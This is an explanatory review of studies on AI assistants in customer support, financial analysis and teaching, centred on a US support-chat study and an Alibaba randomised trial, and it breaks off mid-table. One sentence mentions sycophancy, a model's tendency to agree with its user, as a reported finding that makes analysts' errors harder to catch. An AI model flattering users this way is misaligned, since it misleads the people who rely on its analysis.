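# AI assistance in customer support, financial analysis and teaching

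## The three jobs, the tools and how their effects are measured

Customer support, financial analysis and teaching all consist largely of reading, writing and explaining. A support worker answers customers' questions by chat, phone or email. A financial analyst studies companies and markets for people who invest or lend money. A sell-side analyst does this at a brokerage or bank and publishes research and earnings forecasts for investors. A teacher prepares and gives lessons and judges what pupils have learned. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, generate text in response to written instructions, which overlaps with much of each job. Since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, software companies have built these models into help-desk programs, financial data services and lesson-planning sites, and many workers use a general chatbot in a separate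 window.

### What the work consists of

Labour economists usually break an occupation into tasks and ask about each one separately, because a new technology rarely takes over a whole job at once. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used teaching as its example in an early 2026 study of the labour market: AI can mark homework, but it cannot manage a classroom. Divided in the same way, the three jobs look like this:

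| Job | Task | Drafting or summarising? |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Diagnosing: working out what went wrong from the customer's account and the company's records | Partly (summarising the history) |
| Support | Replying | Yes |
| Support | Calming an upset customer | Partly (the wording, not the decision about what to offer) |
| Analysis | Gathering: company filings, earnings calls, news | Yes |
| Analysis | Modelling: projecting a company's accounts in a spreadsheet | No |
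| Analysis | Forecasting: choosing the numbers to stand behind | No |
| Analysis | Writing research notes | Yes |
| Teaching | Planning lessons and making materials | Yes |
| Teaching | Explaining | Partly (written examples, not the live exchange) |
| Teaching | Marking | Partly (comments, not the grade) |
| Teaching | Managing a class | No |

A language model may still be able to do a task marked "no" in the last column. IBTimes UK's article on Anthropic's study lists modelling, along with data retrieval and summarising, as analysts' work that suits these systems, and a financial model is, after all, made of formulas and code. The tasks differ in how a person can judge the result. A support worker can read a draft reply and see whether it answers the question, but an analyst can check a forecast only when the company reports its earnings, perhaps months later.

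del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, a review of the research, draw a related line between simple and complex tasks. They look at how much knowledge a task needs, how clear its goal is, how far it depends on other tasks and how much context it requires, and they class a task as complex if it is demanding in at least three of these respects. A password reset is simple by that test. An earnings forecast is complex, and so is keeping thirty children at work.

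### Who decides what to do with the output

The most cautious arrangement is augmentation, in which a person still does the job and decides what to do with the AI's output. For example, a support worker sees a proposed reply beside the chat and can send, edit or ignore it, while a teacher might ask for a worksheet and rewrite half of it.

An employer can also let the AI act while a person supervises. An AI agent, meaning a language-model system that carries out a task in several steps by itself, handles a whole customer chat while a support worker monitors it, possibly along with several others. If the agent gets stuck or the customer gets angry, the worker takes over, which support departments call escalation. Alternatively, the AI acts alone, and no employee reads its replies before the customer does. This is full automation, in which the system completes a task that a person used to do.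 Supervised agents also automate most of the chat, but they give the worker the new task of noticing when a conversation between the agent and a customer is going wrong.

These labels describe what a person may do with the output, which can differ from what they do in practice. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe "passive pasting", in which workers hand in AI output without changing it. An employer who sees a person press the send button may count this as augmentation, but if the person has not read the draft, it is automation.

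### Who uses the tools, and for what

*From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, notes that researchers have no agreed measure of workers' use of generative AI. Surveys differ in the period they ask about and in what they count as AI, so small differences between their usage figures mean little.

Anthropic offers a rough measure for comparing support and analysis, which is the share of an occupation's tasks that people already do with Claude. A task counts if a language model could in theory at least double its speed and if it turns up often enough in work-related use. Automated use gets full weight, and use that augments a person's work gets half. On this measure, CBS News reports 70% for customer service representatives and 57% for financial and investment analysts. These figures are shares of tasks rather than people, and they cover only one company's product.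 Teachers are not among the ten most exposed occupations. Using the same data, Euronews (2026) put observed use at 30% of what is theoretically possible in business and finance, and at the same level in education and library work. Anthropic's explanations for such gaps include legal constraints, software requirements and the need for a human to verify the output.

In customer support, the most recent figures mostly count organisations and come from companies that sell the software. Salesforce reports that 66% of customer service organisations now use AI agents, up from 39% in 2025. That figure includes any organisation with an AI agent somewhere, however, and frontline workers give a more modest picture. The *2026 Agentic AI in Customer Service Index* (2026), a survey by the vendor Typewise of just over 200 frontline workers in the United States, Britain and Germany, found that 81% of teams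 still ran AI as disconnected tools. Of the workers, 72% said AI improved efficiency and 42% said it reduced their workload. In a Philippine survey reported by Newsbytes.PH (2026), respondents estimated that AI handles about 40% of service cases, and support workers with AI said it saved them about four hours a week on routine cases. The human job seems to be widening as a result. Of 321 service leaders surveyed by Gartner (2026), 85% were expanding their support workers' responsibilities.

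The closest current figures for financial analysts cover the whole finance industry, including bank clerks and insurance staff. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 29% of American finance employees used AI daily in August 2026, compared with 16% of all employees. In late 2025, 64% of finance employees used AI at all, according to Gallup figures reported by The HR Digest. In South Korea, *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) found that 51.8% of workers used generative AI for work, and that use was much higher among professional, managerial and office staff than among service and sales workers.

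Teachers are much better surveyed. In the United States, a Gallup poll found that 59% of school educators used AI tools in the 2025–26 school year (Brenan, *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*, 2026). Use among US teachers rose from 34% in 2023 to 61% in 2025 (Langreo, *More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms. Here’s Why*, 2026), but growth may have paused. Langreo's later article, *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (2026), reported steady use over the past year. British figures are higher and were still rising in 2026. In the National Education Union's *State of education* survey of February 2026, 76% of teachers in English state schools used AI, up from 53% a year before. A YouGov poll of 1,033 British teachers in June found that eight in ten did (Kenney, *AI use ‘cuts teacher workload but not hours worked’, study suggests*).

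Teachers use AI mostly for drafting. Of the AI users in the YouGov poll, 76% made lesson resources, 39% wrote letters or emails to parents and 39% wrote pupil reports, while only 8% marked or graded work. The union's figure for marking is 7%. American Institutes for Research's *Teaching With AI* (2026), a study of one American district, likewise found more use for planning and parent communication than for grading or feedback. *From novelty to normal* (Wespieser, 2026) gives a much higher figure for marking, 46% of AI users in English schools, but calls this use limited in depth and concludes that most use lies outside marking and live teaching. The low figures are therefore probably the better guide to routine grading. Everyday use may also be lower than the headline figures suggest, since only 14% of teachers in Wespieser's survey had used AI, even in part, to plan their most recent lesson.

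### When a draft saves time

Two American teachers in Michigan Public's *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet* (2026) had opposite experiences using AI to write questions. Michele Naber, who teaches biology, said that writing multiple-choice questions used to take upwards of an hour and now takes five minutes. Joann Purcell, who teaches mathematics, found it easier to write questions from scratch than to hunt for mistakes in AI-written ones. In Wespieser's survey, 35% of non-users likewise believed that AI would not save them time because its output needs checking.

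Both teachers can be right, because the gain depends on the checking cost: the time and attention needed to verify and correct a draft before using it. Beyond that, some errors get past the check, and they cost something too. Put together:

expected cost of using a draft = checking time + (chance of a caught error × time to fix it) + (chance of a missed error × its cost)

Take a support reply that needs 10 minutes to write by hand and 2 minutes to check as an AI draft. One draft in five is wrong. Fixing a wrong draft means writing the reply afresh, which takes 10 minutes, and a missed error costs 60 minutes of somebody's time later on. In minutes per reply:

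| What the worker does | Checking | Fixing caught errors | Missed errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches nine errors in ten | 2 | 0.18 × 10 = 1.8 | 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 | 5 |
| Catches half | 2 | 0.10 × 10 = 1 | 0.10 × 60 = 6 | 9 |
| Sends the draft unread | 0 | 0 | 0.20 × 60 = 12 | 12 |

So the same tool halves the cost of a reply, or barely changes it, or makes things worse than having no tool at all. The break-even point lies at four errors caught in ten. (The sum treats the hand-written reply as free of errors. People make mistakes too, and counting theirs would improve the case for the draft.)

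The person checking replies may not see the errors they miss, which fall on the customer or on whichever colleague handles the complaint. Without counting those errors, the careful worker spends 3.8 minutes per reply and the careless one spends 3, so a manager who looks only at handling time would prefer the careless one. Studies of support should therefore also track repeat contact, meaning a customer who comes back about the same problem within a set number of days.

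The formula also suggests that a tool's output should be easy to check, as well as having fewer errors. Lozovoy (2026), in *What Broke When We Put AI Into Our Research Process*, argues that AI in investment research needs traceable sources, clear rules and visible gaps. A figure linked to the filing behind it takes less time to check, and a marked gap is hard to miss. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, presumably makes errors harder to catch, since an analyst is least likely to notice an error that confirms what they already thought. Kanokogi (2026), in *Now AI Can Pass Mock Exams. Can it Replace Investment Analysis?*, finds that AI that scores well on investment exams still has this tendency.

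### How researchers measure the effects

Most of the usage surveys also ask people whether AI saves them time, and the answers are favourable but hard to interpret. In Brenan's figures, 64% of AI-using educators said it freed time for what mattered most to them, while 7% said it lost them time, according to Utecht (2026), in *Teachers Using AI Got Time Back. Now Protect It*. Half of the British users in Kenney's report said AI eased their workload, but only 35% said they worked fewer hours. People are bad at judging what would have happened without the tool. They also choose whether to use it, and keen users may have been faster, or more overworked, to begin with.

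In a randomised trial, researchers randomly decide who gets the tool instead of letting people choose, so that on average the two groups differ in nothing else. They then compare the groups' results. The difference is the effect of access, which statisticians call the intention-to-treat effect. It is the average change from getting the tool, whether or not a person uses it. This is the relevant number for an employer who is thinking of buying the tool for everyone, since some of the staff will ignore the tool there too.

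A worker who plans to use the tool needs to know the effect of use, or local average treatment effect. Comparing users with non-users could mislead, because people who choose to use the tool may differ from those who don't. Researchers instead divide the effect of access by the share of people using the tool in the group with access minus the share using it in the group without. The trial of a chat assistant at the Chinese company Alibaba provides figures for this calculation. The method is valid only if access affects results solely through use and discourages nobody from using AI. The estimate applies to people who use the tool because they were given access, who may differ from enthusiasts who would have found it anyway.

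Often a tool isn't assigned at random. A company gives it to one office first, or a software supplier adds it to a product that only some people have. Researchers can then use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in the group that got the tool with the change in a group that did not. Suppose a team with a new assistant cuts its average chat from 40 minutes to 34, while a team without one goes from 38 to 36. The first team improved by 6 minutes and the second by 2, so the estimated effect of the assistant is a saving of 4 minutes per chat. The teams can start at different levels, but the method assumes that without the tool both would have changed by the same amount. If the first team also got a new manager that month, the estimate includes the manager's effect. Anthropic used the same method to study unemployment, comparing the workers most exposed to AI with those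 whose tasks hardly appear in its data.

Measured effects depend on the setting as well as the method. In their review, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found productivity gains of roughly 20–60% in controlled trials, 15–30% in field experiments, and generally less in natural experiments, where researchers study a change they did not arrange. They interpret the decline as a sign of difficulty putting the tools into practice. The choice of task probably contributes too, because over 70% of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks, and a gain on one such task shrinks when averaged over a working week.

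Nearly all of this evidence is also older than the models now on sale. A company has to install the tool, researchers need months of records from before and after, and analysis and publication take longer still. In November 2026, for example, Klement recommended that investors read a new paper about a feature that the data provider FactSet had introduced in 2023 (*The upside of AI for investment analysis*, 2026). Most studies in the 2025 review tested GPT-based models, and few tested Claude or Gemini.

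Better models can change which arrangement works best, as well as improve the results. Suppose that one draft in twenty is wrong in the support example, instead of one in five. The average time lost per draft falls from 5 minutes to 2.75 for a careful worker, and from 12 minutes to 3 if every draft is sent unread. A worker who catches only half the errors loses 3.75 minutes, and would now do better not to check at all. An accurate trial of an older model can therefore mislead an employer about which arrangement to choose today. The harm from a missed error also has to be measured separately for each job, since a wrong figure in a published forecast may do far more damage than the loss of an hour.

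## Reply suggestions for support workers at a US software company

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) was the first large study of generative AI in an ordinary workplace. It followed 5,172 customer support workers, whose employer began giving many of them an AI assistant in late 2020. The assistant ran on GPT-3, which OpenAI released more than two years before ChatGPT. The model was long out of date by the time the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the final version of the study in 2025.

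The employer is a large American company that sells business software to small firms. Most of its support workers live in the Philippines and answer technical questions from American business owners by chat. A typical chat took about 40 minutes, mostly because it took time to diagnose the problem. Each customer went to the next available worker, so workers with the assistant did not get easier questions than workers without it.

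### How the assistant worked

The AI company that supplied the assistant trained GPT-3 further on a large set of past support chats, each labelled with whether the worker solved the problem, how long the chat took, and whether the employer regarded that worker as a top performer. The company used these labels to steer the model towards the kinds of replies that successful workers gave. It then trained the model again to favour empathy and relevant technical documents, and to avoid unprofessional language.

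Examples are useful because much of what good support workers do is hard to put in a manual. For instance, they tend to ask more questions before settling on a diagnosis, which takes longer at first but keeps them from solving the wrong problem.

The assistant showed the worker, but not the customer, suggested replies and links to the company's internal documentation, based on the conversation so far. Earlier messages can change the right answer. If a customer can't track an employee's hours during business trips, they need to upgrade if they've said they have the standard version of the software, but the worker has to find the fault if they've said they have the premium version. The worker could send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it, which makes this a clear case of augmentation. The assistant offered nothing where the model had too little training data, and 30–40% of chats normally had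 no suggestions. Workers followed 38% of the suggestions they received, including those they retyped in similar words.

The company could not give everyone the assistant at once. Each worker first had to attend a three-hour online session, only two people ran the sessions, and the budget limited the number of licences. Managers also avoided sending a whole team to the same session, since customers would have had to wait. As a result, two people on the same team could get the assistant months apart, which made it possible to compare them using difference-in-differences.

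However, managers chose who got the assistant first, and the workers they chose were already better than average. Workers who eventually got the assistant had been resolving 2.0 problems an hour without it, against 1.7 for those who never got it. Adjusting only for date and location gives an estimated gain of 24%. Comparing each worker with their own earlier record, and adjusting for growing experience, lowers the estimate to 15%. The company had also run a small randomised pilot in August 2020. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not identify its control group, but the 22 workers who got the assistant in the pilot improved by about as much as those in the main study.

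### Faster for most, slightly worse for the best

These are the average effects of access:

| Measure | Average before | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Problems resolved per hour | 1.97 | +0.30 (15%) |
| Minutes per chat | 43 | −3.7 (8.5%) |
| Chats handled per hour | 2.4 | +0.37 (15%) |
| Share of chats resolved | 82% | +1.3 points (not statistically significant) |
| Net promoter score (customers who would recommend the worker, minus those who would not) | 80 | −0.1 (practically none) |

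Chats became only 8.5% shorter, but workers often have several open at once, and the assistant seems to have made this easier.

The gain varied widely between workers. Those in the bottom fifth on earlier performance resolved 36% more problems per hour, and the estimated gain for less skilled and less experienced workers was roughly 30%. (The 2023 draft of the same study gave 14% overall and 34% for novices, and news reports still quote both pairs of figures.) New workers without the assistant began at about 1.8 problems an hour and took eight to ten months to reach 2.5. New workers who had it from the start reached 2.5 in two months.

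Workers with more than a year's experience resolved no more problems per hour than before. Their chats got a little faster, but they solved a slightly smaller share of problems and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Both declines were statistically significant, and a later trial at Alibaba also found lower quality among top performers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that the suggestions distract good workers, or tempt them to accept an adequate reply when they could write a better one. Experts also have to check the drafts like anyone else, but using them saves less time because experts already know what to say.

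### Did the workers learn anything?

A novice who sends good suggestions will look like a better support worker even if their own skills haven't improved. The "passive pasting" that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe likewise raises doubt about whether beginners became more skilled in many of the experiments where they gained the most.

The assistant sometimes broke down. On the morning of 10 September 2020, for example, a software engineer at the supplier crashed the system, and almost no chats received suggestions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the larger failures to measure how long chats took without the assistant. Workers who had had it for only a month were not much faster during failures than before they got it, but after three months they were faster. This improvement appeared only among workers who had followed the suggestions closely in their first month, while those who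 had mostly ignored them were no faster, however long they had had the assistant.

This is good evidence that workers learned something, but a poor measure of how much. The estimates imply that, compared with before the assistant arrived, chats were 10–15% shorter when it was working and 15–25% shorter during failures. It would be odd for chats to be shorter without the assistant's help than with it. Failures were rare, and the chats during them may have been unusual. Workers who readily used the suggestions may also have been quicker learners in general.

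Other evidence makes learning more plausible. Janssen's *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* studied a financial services company that used AI to give call-centre staff feedback and guide their training. Calls became 10% shorter. Newer staff gained more, because they spent less time putting customers on hold. At the software company, by contrast, workers had previously relied for feedback on short weekly meetings with a manager, who had time to review only a few of their chats and often just told them to be quicker.

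### Whose knowledge was it?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the pattern to the assistant spreading top workers' practices to everyone else. This would explain why novices gain so much and experts so little, since the assistant suggests what experts already do.

The text of the chats offers some support. The paper scores how similar two sets of messages are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical in meaning. Messages from high- and low-skilled workers scored 0.55 against each other before the assistant and 0.61 among workers who had it. That is a fair increase, given that one worker's own messages score only 0.67 from month to month. The less skilled workers changed their writing more. However, the score would also rise if both groups sent more of the same suggestions, and the paper calls this evidence only suggestive because the topics of the chats may also have changed.

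The assistant could also have helped novices in ways that had little to do with their colleagues, such as by improving their English. The researchers used Google's Gemini model to give workers' messages two ratings from 1 to 5, one for how easy they were to understand and one for how much they sounded like a native speaker of American English. (Filipino workers often wish customers a blessed day, which is correct but unusual in the United States.) Most workers already scored above 4, but both ratings rose with the assistant, and they rose more in the Philippines than in the United States. GPT-3 had been trained on an enormous amount of American English before it was trained on any support chats, so it probably didn't need top performers' examples to help with this.

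Links to documentation may also explain the time savings. The assistant shortened chats about payroll and account access, which make up half of the total, by about 10%. It shortened chats about moderately rare problems by 14% and those about the rarest by 11%. Among problems that were equally common overall, workers saved the most time on those they had personally met least often. So the assistant supplied knowledge that workers lacked, but that knowledge could have come from either the links or the suggested replies modelled on those of experts.

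The spread of top workers' practices therefore probably explains part of the result, but nobody knows how much, because the study only compares people who had the assistant with people who didn't. To measure how much, the supplier would have to train a second version without the top-performer labels and give it to another group of workers.

### Are the experts paid for it?

According to the 2023 draft, support workers at the company were generally not paid extra when their chats improved the model. They earned an hourly wage plus bonuses, which managers estimated at 20–40% of take-home pay. The bonuses usually depended on chats per hour and the share of problems solved.

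The bonus system may even work against top performers. The managers thought the assistant had probably raised some workers' bonuses, but said companies commonly tighten targets when too many workers meet them. Top performers would then face harder targets despite having gained almost nothing from the assistant. The study lacked the pay records needed to check whether this happened.

The supplier has its own reason to care, because future versions of the model will have fewer new solutions to train on if top workers stop thinking up their own. These workers increasingly used the suggestions over time, even though the quality of their chats fell slightly. The study found no sign that this had made newer versions less useful, since workers who joined later, and so started with a newer version, gained as much in their first month as the early ones. But the study covers only months, and the company's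 products and customers' questions were fairly stable. One manager said some contact centres already have skilled workers whose job includes reviewing the AI's suggestions and writing better ones.

The employer's gain is easier to see. A rough calculation in the study suggests that the company could have handled the same number of problems in 12% fewer hours of work. The study has no data on whether the company hired fewer people, and better service might lead more customers to ask for help.

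### Friendlier customers and the workers' own mood

Support workers get a lot of abuse from customers, including swearing and messages typed in capitals. The assistant seems to have reduced this abuse. On a scale from −1 for hostile to 1 for friendly, customers' messages averaged 0.14 before the assistant was introduced and rose by 0.18 afterwards. The workers' messages, already at 0.89, hardly changed. Requests for a manager, which customers had made in about 6% of chats, fell by almost a quarter.

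Customers became nicer but gave the workers no better scores afterwards, which is a little puzzling. The share of problems solved barely changed, so perhaps the scores depend mainly on whether the problem was solved.

Among workers with under six months in the job, the departure rate was also about 10 percentage points lower with the assistant, from a starting level of 25%. The evidence for this is weaker than for the productivity results. A person leaves only once, so workers could not be compared with their earlier selves, and managers may have given licences to people they expected to stay.

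Two studies at an American meal-delivery company look more closely at the tone of chats and at how workers feel. The company randomly varied the dates in 2021 on which its chat staff got an assistant. Zhang and Narayandas, in *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents* (2025), describe it as a natural-language-processing model that the supplier, L.ai, had trained on more than 3 million customer service conversations. L.ai grew out of Crisis Text Line, a charity that offers mental health support by text message. The assistant's suggested replies followed four steps: an offer to help, an apology, an acknowledgement of the customer's feelings, and thanks. This specialised tool predates ChatGPT, and L.ai did not update the model during the study. The researchers later used a newer model, Meta's Llama 3.1, to classify the messages, but the support workers never had access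 to it.

The study covers 138 workers and over 250,000 chats. *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* (2026), the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the research, reports that workers with suggestions answered each message 22% faster and wrote more messages. Their replies contained more information and more solutions, but empathy increased most. Newcomers again gained the most, with an improvement equivalent to nearly five months of experience.

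The web appendix to *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* gives examples of where reply suggestions helped and where they did not. When a customer wanted to cancel because of dietary restrictions, the assistant suggested offering a low-fat plan instead, and such conversations ended noticeably more positively. Customers who complained repeatedly were harder to please. One kept getting the wrong delivery because of problems at a new fulfilment centre. The assistant could help the worker explain this and offer credit, but the customer replied that it was "not a solution". Customers who had just dealt with a failed chatbot also mistook very fast human replies for those of another bot, and slower replies improved their mood.

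The workers' feelings were more mixed than the lower staff turnover at the software company might suggest. Zhang and Narayandas asked staff to rate their happiness on a seven-point scale at the end of each day. Those with the assistant were less happy on average, although people who worked only in chat were happier with it, especially if they were new. The drop came from people who also answered phone calls or emails, where they had no assistant. On days when they did, they felt worse than colleagues who had never had the assistant, presumably because they now knew the work could be easier.

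The assistant also made both "very happy" and unhappy days less common for workers. In interviews, workers said they found it rewarding to solve a customer's problem. They may feel they deserve less of the credit when they only have to click on a suggested solution.

### When skilled workers gain more

*When and How Artificial Intelligence Augments Employee Creativity* (Temple University's Translational Research Center, 2025) summarises a telemarketing experiment at a company that sold credit cards by phone. The company randomly assigned 3,144 potential customers either to teams that worked with AI or to all-human teams. Half of the 40 workers had AI. Workers with AI successfully answered 2.33 times as many questions that lay outside the AI's training, which the researchers used as a measure of creativity, and sales nearly doubled. Most of the gain went to the more skilled workers.

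Here, an AI bot called customers itself rather than suggesting replies to workers. It followed a script and found out whether the customer was interested. If so, a person took over and tried to make the sale. Xueming Luo, one of the researchers, told Temple University (2025) that about 90% of people who get a cold call say they aren't interested. The bot handled those rejections, so the workers spent their time on serious customers with difficult questions.

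In interviews with 28 of the workers, the skilled ones liked this. They had more energy and used it to invent new sales arguments. The less skilled ones also talked to more serious customers, but often couldn't persuade them, and felt nervous and demoralised. Luo, Jia and colleagues report in *From Mundane to Creative* that every group did better in its sales calls with AI, so the weaker workers did not lose sales overall, although they no longer had the easy part of their day.

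The two results fit together once the remaining work is taken into account. At the software company, novices struggled most with knowing what to say next, and the assistant helped with exactly that. At the telemarketing company, the bot took over what anyone could do and left the part that required skill. (The experiment is also much smaller, with probably only about ten people in each skill group using AI, so the exact size of the gap deserves less trust than its direction.)

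Customer support today increasingly combines both designs. If the cases AI handles alone are mostly simple, new support workers now start with harder questions than new workers did in 2020. The assistant that suggests replies is presumably also much better than GPT-3 and would give good advice on more of the rare problems. None of these experiments tested a current model, so we can't tell from them which change matters more to beginners.

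The less skilled telemarketers wanted more training and thought they could use the scripts their better colleagues had come up with. Most of the skilled ones were willing to add those scripts to the AI's knowledge bank. Employers could then try having an assistant like the software company's show the scripts to less skilled workers during a call, when they no longer have the bot's help.

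## A chat assistant for new support workers at Alibaba

The Chinese company Alibaba tested a chat assistant in a randomised trial. At the US software company, managers chose who got the assistant first, so the evidence from there depends on statistical adjustments. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,940 support workers on Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site, all with less than a year in the job. Alibaba gave 2,895 of them the assistant for four weeks, from 23 January to 19 February 2024, while the other 3,045 carried on as before. Records from the previous four weeks show how each worker performed without it.

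The work was more routine than at the software company. More than three quarters of the chats were about refunds, and the average chat lasted just under eight minutes, compared with 40 there. Customers reached a worker only if a chatbot hadn't solved their problem first. The worker then followed Alibaba's standard procedure for that kind of problem, a decision tree that sets out what to ask and what to offer. Workers usually had two or three chats open at once.

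### Two suggested lines

At the start of a chat, the assistant showed the worker a diagnosis and a solution. The diagnosis might be that the customer was waiting for the seller to approve an exchange, and the solution an offer to speed it up. The worker could send the text with one click, copy and edit it, or ignore it. Alibaba had trained the language model behind the assistant on past chats, order details and customer information.

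Workers used the suggestions in 21.5% of chats, and in four out of five of those they sent the text unedited. Of the workers with access, 18% never used a suggestion and 6% used one in every chat. Newer workers and those with lower ratings used the assistant more. Use also grew over the four weeks, almost entirely because workers sent more suggestions unedited.

The suggestions were only two lines long, and workers took six to eight seconds on average to accept or reject one. They may not have checked them closely, since they used 22.8% of the suggestions that matched the type of problem they recorded at the end of the chat and 19.1% of those that didn't. This test is crude, because a harmless line such as "How may I help you?" often counts as a mismatch. In a survey of 834 workers five months later, two-thirds said they tended to follow the suggestions at busy times, when they have the least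 time to check them.

The assistant is nearly three years old. Alibaba gave it to all its support workers the day after the trial ended, and *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a later trial on Taobao of a system that handles chats by itself. Evidence on newer models may also come from *Boundaries of Generative AI Capabilities in Multi-tasking Environments*, a trial at a customer service company planned for March to October 2026. It examines whether AI works better as an assistant or as an autonomous worker.

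### From access to use

These are the average effects of access:

| Measure | Average before | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | 36 seconds | −7.9% |
| Length of chat | 475 seconds | −1.1% |
| Customer rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.46 | +0.042 |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | 35% | −1.2 points |
| Repeat contacts within three days | 39% | 0.0 points |

(Ni and colleagues give the first figure as 8.2%, which is the change in the logarithm of the time. The percentage is slightly smaller.)

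All the changes are small. A rise of 0.042 points is equivalent to one customer in 24 giving one more star. The assistant could hardly have saved much time, because it helped only with the opening of each chat, and workers already identified most problems quickly. Identifying every problem immediately would have shortened chats by only about 8%.

Another reason for the small averages is that workers ignored most of the suggestions. The effect of use corrects for this. Workers without access couldn't use the assistant at all, so the calculation needs only the share of chats in which workers with access used it. For the ratings, Ni and colleagues estimate this share at 22.8%. It differs a little from the 21.5% above because they average over working days instead of chats, and leave out days on which a worker got no ratings. The effect of use is then:

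0.042 ÷ 0.228 = 0.184 points

The ratio of the two effects (0.042 ÷ 0.184) implies that access led to use in about 23% of chats. The same method gives a cut of about 28% in the time to identify the problem and 4% in the length of the chat.

The 0.184 points are the estimated gain for a worker who goes from using the suggestions in no chats to using them in every chat. Few workers did that, so the estimate depends on the gain growing in proportion to use. It also depends on the assistant having no effect unless the worker sends its text. The second assumption is doubtful, because a worker could read the diagnosis and then type their own reply, which the records would count as no use.

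To test this, Ni and colleagues looked at the workers who had access but never used a suggestion. These workers identified problems no faster than before, as the method requires, but their ratings rose by an estimated 0.039 points, almost as much as the average for everyone with access. Ni and colleagues treat this as no effect because it isn't statistically significant, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true figure could as easily be 0.08 as zero. If some of the gain came from just reading the suggestions, dividing by the share of chats with recorded use overstates the effect of sending them, though the estimated effect of access would still be sound.

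### Happier customers who still came back

Customers gave higher ratings even though the assistant did not reduce repeat contacts. The estimate for repeat contacts is precise enough to rule out a change of more than about half a percentage point.

Ni and colleagues attribute this to Alibaba's rules. The standard procedures limit what a worker may offer and didn't change during the trial, so workers with the assistant had no new remedies and no more authority than their colleagues. In the exchange example, the assistant can help the worker more quickly offer to hurry the seller, but the seller still has to agree.

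When workers used the assistant, they replied about 6% faster over the whole chat, and about 8% faster in the closing stage, when the assistant no longer offered anything. They also sent more messages for each one the customer sent. Customers wrote shorter messages, uploaded fewer pictures and more often answered with just a word or two, such as "okay" or "thanks". They could confirm what the worker already knew instead of having to explain the problem and photograph the evidence.

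Customers rated only about 15% of chats, so the average rating could have risen because different customers chose to leave one. That seems unlikely, because customers were just as likely to leave a rating whether or not the worker had the assistant.

Scores at the US software company hadn't risen, but Alibaba's customers evidently cared about more than whether the problem was solved. The timing of the ratings may also matter, because Taobao asks for them as soon as the chat ends, when a customer may have only a promise that the seller will respond within two hours. A clear, quick promise could earn a good rating even if the customer has to come back the next day.

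Judging the assistant by ratings alone would therefore overstate how much it improved the service, while judging it by repeat contacts alone would miss its benefit to customers. Repeat contacts are probably the more expensive problem for Alibaba, because nearly two in five customers come back and each of them takes up staff time again.

### Lower ratings for the top fifth

Ni and colleagues also sorted the workers into five equal groups by their average rating in the month before the trial. They estimate that access raised ratings by 0.812 points in the bottom fifth, 0.185 in the next and 0.076 in the middle. Access had no clear effect in the fourth group. In the top fifth, ratings fell by 0.283 points, the share of dissatisfied customers rose by 7 percentage points and repeat contacts rose by 0.9 points. Repeat contacts didn't change significantly in any other group.

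If these estimates are right, the assistant did real harm to the service that the best workers gave.

Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant disrupted the way top workers juggled several chats. When these workers used it, the time they spent away in other chats rose by about a quarter, and they took 15–20% longer to reply in the later stages of a chat. Half of their switches were to the opening stage of another chat, where the assistant offered suggestions. Most of the additional repeat contacts came within ten minutes, which would fit with customers returning to finish a chat that had lost the worker's attention. Ni and colleagues call this evidence suggestive because the switching was not randomly assigned.

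They also tested other explanations:

- **Harder cases.** Top workers might have received more difficult problems during the trial. However, the mix of refunds, exchanges, repairs and so on stayed about the same in every group.
- **Worse suggestions.** The assistant might have diagnosed top workers' cases less accurately. In fact, its diagnosis matched the worker's final record about equally often for the top and bottom fifths.
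- **Too much trust.** Top workers might have relied on poor suggestions. But they used the assistant much less, at 18% of chats on an average day against 39% for the bottom fifth, and they were about as selective as other workers.
- **Time spent checking.** Top workers might have lost time by verifying the suggestions. They took 6.4 seconds to decide, while the bottom fifth took 7.7, and they were not significantly slower to reply in the opening stage.

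The later survey likewise found top-ranked workers more sceptical. Of these, 62% agreed that the suggestions helped their work, compared with 71% of low-ranked workers. (The survey was anonymous and included people with more than two years in the job, who can't have been in a trial of newcomers, so it describes Alibaba's support workers more generally.)

These checks make it unlikely that overreliance or slow checking explains the decline. But they all rest on the assumption that the assistant caused the decline, and top workers' ratings might have fallen without it.

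### What would have happened without the assistant

Ratings depend partly on luck. A worker who gets several furious customers in one month will probably get fewer in the next, and their average will rise without any help. Ratings will probably fall after an unusually good month for the same reason. This effect, called regression to the mean, occurs in any group that researchers select for extreme results. Ni and colleagues grouped the workers by their ratings in the same month they used as the baseline for measuring change.

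Workers received about 37 ratings each in the month before the trial, and individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.8 points. Luck would therefore typically move a worker's average away from their true level by 1.8 ÷ √37, or about 0.3 points. The error is larger for workers with fewer ratings, so they are especially likely to land in the top or bottom fifth by chance.

Learning adds to this. The average worker had been in the job for only four months, and some of those with low ratings were presumably still learning it. They would have improved during the trial even if their earlier ratings had measured their skill perfectly.

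A randomised trial can deal with both problems. Workers in the bottom fifth without the assistant should rebound and learn just as much as those with it, so subtracting their improvement leaves the effect of the assistant. The total rise among bottom-fifth workers with access should then be clearly larger than the estimated effect. In fact, the two are almost identical:

| Group by earlier rating | Before, with access | During, with access | Change | Estimated effect of access | Implied change without access |
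|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom fifth | 2.184 | 2.981 | +0.797 | +0.812 | −0.015 |
| Second | 2.881 | 3.145 | +0.264 | +0.185 | +0.079 |
| Middle | 3.271 | 3.406 | +0.135 | +0.076 | +0.059 |
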